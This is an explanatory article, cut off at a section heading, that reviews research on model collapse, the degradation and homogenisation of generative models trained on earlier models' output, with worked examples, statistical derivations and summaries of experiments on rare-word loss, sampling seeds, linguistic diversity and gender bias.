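# Model collapse, homogenised language model output, and deliberate degradation through training data

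## What model collapse and homogenisation mean

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when developers train a generative model (a program that produces text, images or other data) on the output of an earlier one, then repeat the process with each new model. Researchers call each round of training and sampling a generation. Homogenisation is low variety in model output. One model may give nearly the same answer every time, or models from different companies may give nearly the same answer as one another. A collapsing model often loses variety, so the two problems overlap. But homogenisation can occur without repeated training on model output, and a chain of models can get worse without becoming more uniform.

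### How a language model works, and how to score one

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step, which Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write as

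$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters.

Developers set those parameters in stages. In pretraining, they run a very large corpus through the model and adjust the parameters so that the model assigns high probabilities to the continuations that occur in the corpus. They then tune the model on human preferences or automatic rewards, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. To generate text, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities before each draw. Temperatures below 1 make the likely tokens even more likely, and temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together.

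Suppose that in a large collection of garden diaries, the sentence "The bird on the fence was a ..." ends with "robin" 70% of the time, "sparrow" 25% and "hoopoe" 5%. These endings and their probabilities form a distribution. "Hoopoe" is in the distribution's tail, which is where rare words, facts, styles and cases are found.

The usual score for a language model is its cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over real text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model with exactly the right probabilities scores 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.75. No model can do better on this sentence, because the diaries themselves are that unpredictable. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, is easier to interpret. Here it is about 2.1, so the model's prediction is roughly as uncertain as an even choice between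 two words.

Suppose a second model has nearly lost the hoopoe and gives 74% to "robin", 25.9% to "sparrow" and 0.1% to "hoopoe". Its loss is 0.89 and its perplexity 2.4, which looks like a modest decline. But its loss on the hoopoe sentences has risen from 3.0 to 6.9, while its loss on the other 95% of sentences has improved slightly, from 0.63 to 0.58. Because an average can hide such differences, *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critical survey of research on model collapse, distinguishes two quantities. Population risk is the expected loss over all real data, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\ell(f_t(x))]$, where $P$ is the real distribution, $f_t$ the model at generation $t$ and $\ell$ the loss. Tail risk is the same expectation over the rare cases only.

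Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a very small model (nine million parameters) on short children's stories and measured a loss of 1.82, a perplexity of about 6. When they trained each new model only on its predecessor's stories, the tenth had a loss of 2.91, a perplexity of about 18.

### Three separate questions

People often confuse three questions: whether models worsen over generations, whether today's models sound alike, and whether someone could cause either on purpose. *Could machine learning models cause their own collapse?*, a news page from Christ Church, Oxford, describes collapse as AI becoming "increasingly clueless and repetitive". These are two separate claims, since a model could become clueless without becoming repetitive, or the reverse.

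The bird example shows how. Take the first model, the one with exactly the right probabilities, and sample from it at a temperature of 0.5. "Robin" now comes up 88% of the time, "sparrow" 11% and "hoopoe" less than half a percent. The output is more uniform than the diaries, yet nobody has retrained anything, and at a temperature of 1 the hoopoes come back. Someone who read only the output could easily diagnose collapse. To show worsening over generations, a researcher needs a sequence of models and a fixed body of human data to test them against. Evidence that current models sound alike needs no sequence at all, just many outputs collected now. (If people then publish the low-temperature text and a developer trains the next model on it, the sameness does feed a loop, which is how the two problems can join up.)

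Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change the resulting model. Xie and Hu distinguish it from model collapse because a poisoner follows a strategy, whereas collapse generally arises from unintended drift, and because poisoning can affect any kind of model, including those that only classify. The two can overlap, however. An adversary might try to cause collapse by adding model output to the data used to train later models, and the best-known paper on collapse compares its effect to that of troll farms and content farms, which it treats as an older form of long-term poisoning.

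*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses a related term, "knowledge collapse", for a continuous narrowing of ideas that some researchers expect to follow from model collapse, with consequences for society as a whole. Evidence about the error of a chain of models does not establish this further claim.

### Where the term came from

Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*. They had first called the phenomenon "model dementia", but they explain on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that they dropped that name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected. The new term reached a much wider public in July 2024, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

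The *Nature* paper defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which model-generated data pollute the next generation's training set. It distinguishes early collapse, when a model starts to lose information about the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, when the model converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance (spread). The 2023 preprint described late collapse as also involving the entangling of different modes (distinct clusters of cases), but the *Nature* definition drops this and mentions reduced variance instead. In Gizmodo's *AI Learning From Its Own Nonsense Might Just Self-Destruct, Experts Warn*, Shumailov put the loss of variance in the early stage. These differences matter to a reader who wants to check whether a given model has collapsed.

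Model collapse is different from "mode collapse", an older term for a failure in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one neural network to generate images that a second network, trained alongside it, can't tell from real ones. The generator can do well by producing only a few kinds of convincing image and ignoring the rest of the data. Mode collapse happens within a single training run, even if all the training images are real photographs, whereas model collapse happens over a chain of models, each trained on data that includes output from earlier models. The results can look the same, because a chain of models may also end up producing a single kind of output.

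### The eight definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues manually reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and recorded which definition of collapse each one stated or implied. Many papers gave no explicit definition, and some used several. The researchers identified eight definitions in all, which fall into three loose families.

| Family | Definition | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Rising error | Catastrophic increase | Error on real data rises fast and far (how far, papers often leave open) |
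| | Any increase | Error is higher, by whatever amount, than training on real data alone would give |
| | Divergence | Error grows without limit over the generations |
| Deformed distribution | Vanishing variance | Outputs shrink towards a single point |
| | Lost or blurred modes | Whole clusters of real cases disappear or run together |
| | Lost tails | Rare cases disappear while common ones survive |
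| | Invented data | Models produce things that the real distribution does not contain |
| Changed scaling | Changed scaling law | Additional data no longer reduces error at the rate expected from real data |

The scaling law mentioned in the last row is the regular curve along which a model's error falls as its training data grows. A model can be good and still count as collapsed in this sense if its developers now need far more data to improve it further.

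Some of these definitions imply others. Error that grows without limit must eventually exceed any baseline, so divergence implies an increase in error, but error can also increase and then level off. If a distribution's variance vanishes, its tails vanish too, but it can lose its tails and keep most of its variance. The second bird model's error has increased, and it has lost almost all of its tail. It has not collapsed by any other definition in the table, unless a perplexity of 2.4 counts as catastrophic.

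The definitions also differ in less obvious ways. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if one repeatedly fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous bell curve, the variance shrinks to zero and the expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these are separate effects, because the distance grows as the centre of the curve drifts, not as the tails disappear. They find that different definitions are similarly treated as one in the Shumailov team's experiment with a small language model. Later generations produced text that the original model never would have, which is collapse if the term means invented data, but error levelled off, so it is not collapse if the term means divergence.

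Different definitions matter to different people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' view, a search company should worry most about invented facts, while the loss of tails does the most harm to groups that are already underrepresented in the data. They do not argue for one definition over the rest, and they concede that others may find their list incomplete or dispute how they classified particular papers. The list may well be incomplete, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues had earlier counted four meanings of the term, and one of them, "collapse to uniformity", has no obvious row in the table. Later authors have used the list anyway, and *Context Collapse* (2026) sets it out as background. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* still says that the field has no general definition.

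### One figure, two verdicts

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates images, starting with a standard set of face photographs. In one version of the loop, they trained each new model only on synthetic faces. In another, which they call the synthetic augmentation loop, they kept the original photographs in the training set and added synthetic faces from earlier generations. They mainly measured the results by Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A higher number means a worse match.

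Schaeffer and colleagues describe the distance in the augmentation loop as roughly doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed stock of real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the graph but argued that keeping the real data and adding to it avoids collapse, because the curve flattens at a fairly low error.

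Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions of collapse. They say Alemohammad's team implicitly counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team counted only error that grows without limit. If error doubles and then levels off, the two teams can both read the results correctly and still disagree about whether the model collapsed.

This is mostly right, I would say too neat by half were it not that the verbal part of the dispute is real.

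The explanation also comes from one side, since Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both the survey and the Gerstgrasser paper. And Alemohammad and colleagues did state a definition. They call a sequence of models "MAD" (Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease) if its expected distance from the real data grows from generation to generation. This is stricter than requiring only some increase, but looser than requiring divergence, because a quantity can keep growing forever and still stay below a limit, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on stays below 2. A curve that had stopped rising altogether would not meet this definition either. So part of the dispute is about what the curve does next, and a graph of only a handful of generations cannot show that.

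Divergence is a very demanding standard for collapse, because a chain of models could settle at twice the original error, or ten times, without counting as collapsed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran their own experiment on faces, with a different kind of image model, and kept all the data from every generation. Error still rose, though far more slowly than when they discarded the old data, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. That loss looks like collapse under the lost-tails definition, even though the paper's main finding is that collapse can be avoided.

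*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) offers more useful terms. Decline is "mitigated" if error levels off at a worse level than the first model's, and "prevented" only if later generations are at least as good as the first. By these definitions, the disputed graph shows mitigation, which both teams could presumably accept. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses the older framing, contrasting the conclusion that models collapse without fresh data with the conclusion that error stays stable when data accumulates.

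## Why repeated sampling and refitting loses rare content

Researchers disagree much more about what counts as collapse than about what causes it. Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that build up from one generation of models to the next.

They consider statistical approximation error the main one. Each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output, and that sample leaves things out by chance. The error disappears as the sample grows without limit. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the real distribution, however much data it trains on. For example, if the data have two humps and the model is a single bell curve, even the best fit is wrong. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, has its own biases, and the loss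 may be a poor measure of what the developer wants. This error would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

These errors interact. A more flexible model can match the real distribution more closely, but it can also match the accidents of one particular sample and pass them on. Expressivity error alone does damage only once, because after a single bell curve has replaced the two humps, every later bell curve can match the previous one exactly. Sampling error recurs with each new sample, and it is the easiest of the three to calculate.

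### Counting words

Take the simplest possible language model, which ignores context and gives each word the share it had in the training sample. Suppose that a word has a probability of 0.001 and that the next model trains on 1,000 words drawn at random. Each draw misses the word with probability 0.999, so the chance that all of them miss it is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

If that happens, the new model gives the word a probability of zero. It can never produce the word again, and neither can any later model in the chain.

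The word disappears by chance alone. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that this loop is identical to the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model in population genetics of how gene variants become more or less common by chance. A word's expected share in the next generation equals its present share. If the word turns up twice in the sample, its probability doubles, but if it reaches zero, it stays there. Over ten generations, the one-in-a-thousand word has about an 84% chance of disappearing. In the other 16% of chains, it is on average about six times as common as it was at the start, which keeps the average over all chains at one in a thousand.

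If the loop runs long enough, only one word remains. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, call this total collapse and show, as Shumailov and colleagues do, that each word's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. With the bird sentence from the garden diaries, the loop would end with only robins 70% of the time, only sparrows 25% of the time and only hoopoes 5% of the time.

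A simple measure of variety is the chance $H$ that two random draws from the model differ. For the birds it is 1 − 0.7² − 0.25² − 0.05², or about 0.45. Two draws from a newly fitted model amount to two picks from the sample of $n$ words that it trained on. With probability $1/n$, both picks land on the very same item, so they can't differ. Otherwise they land on two items that the old model produced independently, and these differ with the old probability. The expected variety after $t$ generations is therefore

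$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t H_0,$$

which Seddik and colleagues prove in a slightly different form. When $n$ is 1,000, half the variety is gone after about 693 generations.

The ten generations that probably eliminate a one-in-a-thousand word reduce expected variety by only 1%, because rare words hardly affect the chance that two draws differ. So in this model, early collapse (lost tails) can be well advanced when late collapse has barely begun, and someone who tracks only overall variety will miss the lost tails.

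### Fitting a bell curve

For data such as heights or pixel values, the equivalent exercise uses a bell curve (a Gaussian). Each new curve is defined by the mean and variance estimated from $n$ numbers drawn from the previous curve. The usual formula for the variance divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which makes it unbiased, meaning that it gives the true variance when averaged over many samples.

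Each generation therefore multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so the expected variance never changes. Yet in a typical chain the variance shrinks towards zero. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by one of 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the original variance, although the two factors average 1. For large $n$, the typical variance after $t$ generations is roughly $\sigma^2e^{-t/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the original variance. The average across chains stays at $\sigma^2$ because the variance grows very large in a few of them.

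Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 such chains with 100 samples per generation and a starting variance of 1. They treated the mean as known, so each generation re-estimated only the variance. The variance was 0.05 or less in about 10% of the chains after 100 generations, and in more than 70% after 500. But by then the largest variance in any chain was above 10,000, and the average squared error was above 12,000. Most of that average came from a single chain, because a variance of 10,000 gives a squared error of about 100 million, which adds about 10,000 to an average over 10,000 chains.

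Xu and colleagues therefore prefer to define collapse by what probably happens. In their definition, a model collapses if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\lim_{T\to\infty}\Pr\left(\lVert\hat\theta_T-\theta^{*}\rVert\ge\delta\right)=1\quad\text{for some }\delta>0,$$

where $\theta^{*}$ stands for the true parameters and $\hat\theta_T$ for the estimate after $T$ generations. In words, however large the starting sample, a long enough chain almost certainly ends up at least some fixed distance from the truth. They argue that developers train one chain of models, not thousands, so the average over many chains is little help to them. That seems right. But the definition concerns only what happens after infinitely many generations, so it gives the same verdict on a chain that goes wrong after seven generations and on one that goes wrong after seven million.

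The mean of the curve moves too. Each new mean misses the previous one by a random amount, and the variance of that miss is the current variance divided by $n$. The misses are as likely to go one way as the other, so their expected squares simply add up, and since the expected variance stays at $\sigma^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2\right]=\frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With 1,000 samples per generation, this expected squared drift equals the original variance after 1,000 generations, then keeps growing at the same rate indefinitely.

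This drift of the mean is what Schaeffer and colleagues hold responsible for the growing error in the Shumailov team's theorem. The theorem uses the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. For two bell curves in one dimension, it is

$$(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2+(\sigma_t-\sigma_0)^2.$$

The expected value of the part that depends on the means grows without limit, as above, but that of the part that depends on the widths stays bounded. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the width part goes to zero. This is a slip, because a curve that has shrunk to a point still differs in width from the original. In a typical chain the width part tends to $\sigma_0^2$, and its expected value tends to $2\sigma_0^2$. Their conclusion still holds because both limits are finite.

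In a single chain, the mean takes smaller steps as the variance shrinks, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the mean eventually settles at a finite value. Adding up the shrinking steps suggests that this value is typically about one original standard deviation from where the mean started. A chain therefore usually ends with a very narrow distribution centred in somewhat the wrong place. The error grows without limit only in the average over all chains.

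### How long the loss takes

The proof that a word-counting chain must end with a single word doesn't say when. Suresh and colleagues supply the missing rates. If a word occurs $c$ times in the original corpus, and each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, the chance that the word is still present after $k$ generations is at least

$$1-e^{-c/k}.$$

They also give an exact solution for a close variant in which each sample's size varies slightly at random. The table gives survival chances calculated from that solution.

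| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

The number of generations a word survives is roughly proportional to its original count. Suresh and colleagues compared their bounds with results from chains of models built from counts of short word sequences. Each chain started from Wikipedia text and generated a million tokens per generation. The bounds stayed close to the measured number of surviving words, although the proof covers only models that ignore context.

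For the bell curve, the number of generations needed is roughly proportional to the sample size. Suresh and colleagues show that the chance that the standard deviation is still above some small value $\varepsilon$ after $k$ generations is at most $(\sigma_0/\varepsilon)\,e^{-k/(4n-1)}$. With 1,000 samples per generation, this bound gives 95% confidence that nine-tenths of the standard deviation has gone after about 21,000 generations. A typical chain loses that much after about 4,600, and Suresh and colleagues leave the gap between their bound and the exact time as an open problem. For the word-counting model, Seddik and colleagues prove that the expected wait for total collapse is at least of order $n$ and at most of order $n^2$, and their simulations suggest that it is close to order $n$. For the three birds and samples of 1,000, the proven limits are about 670 and 445,000 generations.

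These figures suggest that loss from sampling alone is a minor concern for large corpora. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. A word that occurs 1,000 times in a corpus of that size accounts for only about one token in 15 billion. Yet if every later corpus were the same size and entirely synthetic, the word would have at least an even chance of lasting 1,400 generations.

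However, a large corpus protects only content that occurs in it many times. It will also contain names, facts and turns of phrase that occur once or twice, and the top row of the table applies to these regardless of corpus size.

A real language model also has to learn what follows each run of words, so the relevant sample size is the number of times that run occurs, which may be tiny. Seddik and colleagues therefore expect any single context to collapse fairly quickly. Riis similarly expects distinctive phrases to disappear before the words in them do. He repeatedly refitted a model that predicts each word from the two before it, starting with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and generating 120,000 tokens per generation. As rare two-word contexts vanished, the model had to fall back on shorter ones, and its text became more generic.

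Larger samples in later generations can also slow the loss or stop it. If the variance is known to be 1 and only the mean is re-estimated, Xu and colleagues calculate its expected squared error after $T$ generations as

$$\frac{1}{n}+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{n_t},$$

where $n$ is the size of the original sample and $n_t$ the size of the synthetic sample at step $t$. With a fixed sample size, this grows forever. If each synthetic sample is twice as large as the one before, the total never exceeds $2/n$, even though no new human data enters the loop. Doubling is more than is necessary, and any growth rate of $t^{1+s}$ with $s$ above zero will do. But that result assumes an unbiased estimate. When Xu and colleagues added a small error that always pointed in the same direction, the sample had to grow faster than $t^2$ to prevent collapse. Random errors partly cancel one another, whereas errors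 in a constant direction accumulate.

### Why some chains collapse much faster

Although sampling loss is slow, experiments show damage within about ten generations, partly because the experiments are small. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained chains of simple models that predict each word from the previous two, starting with 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. After twelve generations of training on the models' own output, the training text contained only 20% of its original rare words for Darwin and 18% for Melville. Le had predicted the same percentages from word frequencies alone, with no adjustable numbers, so no other error was needed to explain the losses. The calculation behind the table gives a word that occurs once a 14% chance of lasting twelve generations, and a word that occurs twice a 25% chance, so losses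 of this size are to be expected in such a short text.

Neural networks can lose more or fewer rare words than pure sampling loss predicts. Le also trained a very small transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) that writes one character at a time. After six generations, its training text contained only 4% of the original rare words, largely because the network misspelled most of them in the first round. Its limited capacity and brief training caused losses that can't occur in a word-counting model. But when Le used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and restarted each generation from Meta's original pretrained weights, 59% of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with the 33% predicted from pure sampling loss. Le thinks the pretrained weights probably put lost words back. Any experiment that restarts this way gives each generation a source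 of human text outside the loop.

Neural networks also tend to give some probability to things that never occurred in their training data, which researchers call smoothing. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that smoothing made two kinds of network collapse more slowly than expected from chance alone. So the rule that a lost word can never return applies strictly only to models that estimate probabilities by counting. But smoothing also gives probability to spurious items, so a network can invent things as well as recover lost ones.

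A much faster way to lose rare content is to sample at a low temperature. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, write the effect of a temperature $T$ on a probability $p_i$ as

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose each bird model generates an unlimited sample at a temperature of 0.9, and the next model fits that sample perfectly. After ten generations, "robin" has risen from 70% to 95%, "sparrow" has fallen from 25% to 5%, and "hoopoe" has fallen from 5% to 0.05%. At a temperature of 1, with only 1,000 samples per generation, the hoopoe would have more than a 99% chance of surviving those ten generations, and its expected share would still be 5%. A low temperature reduces every rare item's share in each generation, so a larger corpus does not prevent this loss.

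Marchi and colleagues prove that any sampling temperature other than 1 eventually makes such a loop degenerate unless enough outside data enters at each step. Below 1, the model ends up with a small set of outputs, and above 1 it spreads its probability evenly over a large set. This happens even though the loop keeps all the original data, because the synthetic data grows until the original has little influence on training.

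*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared sampling methods in otherwise identical loops. With SmolLM2, a small open language model, plain sampling at a temperature of 1 raised perplexity on human text only from 13.4 to 14.8 over nine generations. Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and picks the most probable, raised it to 88.9. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 raised it to 23.7 and severely reduced variety. A score for how little each text repeats itself fell from 83 to 24, compared with 89 for human text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search in their well-known OPT-125m experiment, so we can't tell from its results how much damage plain sampling would have done.

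The older GPT-2 behaved differently in the Drayson team's experiment. Plain sampling doubled its perplexity, from 29.3 to 58.6, while a temperature of 0.9 raised it only to 44.6. With plain sampling, GPT-2's text ended up more varied than human writing by the same score, and very unlike human writing in other respects. A likely explanation is that a weaker model gives a good deal of probability to nonsense, and plain sampling passes it on to the next generation. A lower temperature removes some of the nonsense, along with rare words worth keeping.

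## What happened when language models were trained on model output

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment with a language model in *Nature*. They fine-tuned the pretrained model OPT-125m by training it further on wikitext2, a small, specialised dataset of about two million tokens from Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34.

They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. These continuations became the training set for the next model, which wrote the training set for the one after it. A perfect model would have reproduced the articles word for word. The team ran each experiment five times.

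In one version, the later models trained on no original text and made five passes through the data. In the other, they made ten passes, and every round included a random 10% of the original text. Perplexity rose in both versions, but only slightly in the second. The team attributes the smaller rise to the original text, which is plausible, but the versions also differed in the number of passes.

The paper illustrates the damage with a prompt about who designed medieval English church towers. The model trained on real articles continued with a passage about revival architecture. The next generation's output mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation, the text was about something translated into more than 100 languages, and the last example is a list of jackrabbits. This is only one prompt, though, and the text was unreliable from the start, since even the model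 trained on real articles dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century.

### What the levelling-off means

As Schaeffer and colleagues read the team's graphs, perplexity rose, fell back a little and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. If the first model scored 34, the later ones settled somewhere between 38 and 51. That is still much better than the 115 that OPT-125m scored before any fine-tuning, so models trained on generated articles had still learned a good deal about Wikipedia. (The *Nature* paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". A rise from 20 to 28 would be 40%, which fits this range, but then the starting value doesn't match the 34 given elsewhere in the paper.)

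There was no runaway error in this experiment, but human text was still used even in the version that was meant to have none. Every prompt came from the original articles, and the team used real Wikipedia text to choose which model to carry forward. They acknowledge that collapse could be more pronounced in practice because they selected models this way.

Schaeffer and colleagues also think the result does not count as collapse under the lost-tails definition. But average perplexity isn't enough to determine whether the tails were lost, as the hoopoe example showed.

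Another result from the same experiment suggests that variety did shrink. When Shumailov and colleagues used the first model to score text from later generations, a growing share of it consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned very high probability. The invented text mentioned earlier also increased, so the later models seem to have become both more predictable and more prone to strange errors.

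### Repetition caused by reused random numbers

Other experiments have found repeated phrases within a few generations, sooner than one would expect from sampling loss alone. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one cause to the software that generates the text.

They used vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the highest result, so a smaller number makes a token more likely to be picked. For any single text, this method picks each token with exactly the right probability.

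The trouble starts when a user sets one seed (the number that determines a sequence of random draws) for a whole batch of texts. Every text then gets the same draws at the same position. If a token has probability $p$ and its draw is $x$, its chance of winning, averaged over the other tokens' draws, is

$$w_x(p)=\exp\left(-\frac{x(1-p)}{p}\right).$$

Suppose a word has a 10% probability at a certain position and gets a lucky draw of 0.05. It then appears there in about 64% of the texts. The next model trains on those texts and might raise the word's probability to 20%. If the researcher reuses the same seed, the word gets the same draw and appears in about 82% of the new texts.

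Liu and Han tested this with eight pretrained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them. They measured variety as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique, and this fraction started at about 0.98 or higher. The table gives the fraction after three generations for the two models they tested under every seed rule.

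| Random draws | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every text, reused each generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Same for every text, new each generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Different for each text, reused each generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Different for each text, new each generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurred only when the texts shared the same random draws and every generation reused them. By the third generation, the model itself had partly learned the repetition. When Liu and Han gave each text from the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model its own seed, the phrase that had appeared in every text still appeared in 46% of them.

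Reused draws can't explain the results from OPT-125m, because ordinary beam search doesn't use random draws. They may explain some other reports of rapid collapse. Liu and Han examined data that Kazdan and colleagues released with *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), a study that used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In one round, three-quarters of the entries were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each, close to the 64 copies expected from the study's sampling script. Liu and Han do not claim to know how much this affected the study's conclusions, and they did not check other published cases.

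Even when every text had its own seed, perplexity (as scored by a separate model, GPT-2-large) rose by between a third and about 100% over three generations in five of the eight models. The other three became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B ended up producing loops of brackets and punctuation, yet its score for unique sequences stayed near 1 because the nonsense differed from text to text. Most conditions in the study had only one chain, so the exact figures are less certain than the very large contrast in the table.

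### Which parts of language disappear first

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024), by Yanzhu Guo and colleagues, was an early study of variety in model output. According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), by Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, it found that models trained on synthetic text used a narrower range of words, sentence structures and meanings over the generations.

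In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to predict the order in which such things disappear. (Dongxin Guo is not the Guo of the earlier study.) They drew on research into how languages change as each learner passes them to the next. People who learn a language from a limited number of examples tend to make it more regular. If nobody has to communicate with it, it can become too simple to express much.

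Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with 7 billion parameters, over ten generations. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on those passages to create the next. They ran every condition with five random seeds.

One study measured how varied the use of 50 grammatical constructions remained in LLaMA-2's English text. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived until the tenth.

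Rare constructions unsurprisingly went first, since the models sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and ignored the least likely tokens at each step. The difference between kinds of construction is more interesting, but it may also partly reflect how widely people use them. The number of different words that appear in a construction had a correlation of 0.73 with how long it survived, which accounts for about half the variation.

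Guo and colleagues put most weight on a measure of whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. It rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They argue that ordinary model collapse would produce only a decline, while their theory predicts a rise followed by a fall. To check that the rise was not just the removal of messy human writing, they repeated the experiment with artificial text that had perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before it dropped to 0.33. The fall is clear in both cases. The evidence for the rise seems rather thin to me once the messy writing is gone. (When the researchers kept only passages that scored well on comprehension tasks, the score was still 0.48 after ten generations.)

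They also report that the curve of word frequencies, from common words to rarer ones, became less steep, with its exponent dropping from 1.07 to 0.82. They treat this as a sign of narrowing, but a lower exponent alone suggests the opposite, because it means that common words dominate less. The drop could fit with narrowing if the rarest words had disappeared altogether, but the exponent doesn't show whether they did.

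### Whether social bias grows

If common patterns get stronger at the expense of rare ones, stereotypes might get stronger too. Proskurina and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then trained it for five more rounds on biographies it had generated, each beginning with the first 30 tokens of a real one.

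After each round, the model read human-written biographies and chose between the person's actual profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The researchers compared its accuracy for men and women. The average gap across professions, with larger gaps given more weight, grew from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. For attorneys, whom the model had to distinguish from paralegals, the gap in men's favour grew from 20.5 to 49 points. For nurses, the gap in women's favour grew from 9 to 43 points.

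Other results were less consistent. When the researchers prompted the model with three complete biographies instead of the opening of one, the gap rose to 18.8 points by the second round but had fallen back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's overall accuracy on the task had dropped from 80% to 72%. Other tests of bias also gave mixed results. In the version that used openings, one score for gender stereotypes doubled, but the share of sentence pairs in which the model favoured the stereotyped sentence fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

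Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. One of their reasons is that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the bias was growing. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which was increasingly model-generated. A low score there shows only that the text had become easy to predict, not how well the model still handled human writing.

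The better evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. After one round, the MMLU score had barely moved, from 42.1% to 42.0%, but the gap between men and women had grown from 13.2 to 15.8 points. By the third round, the MMLU score was down to 35.5%. The widening gap therefore gave early warning of the decline, but only by a round or two. Training on the human biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2 points, before the model trained on any of its own output.

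### Mixing human and model text

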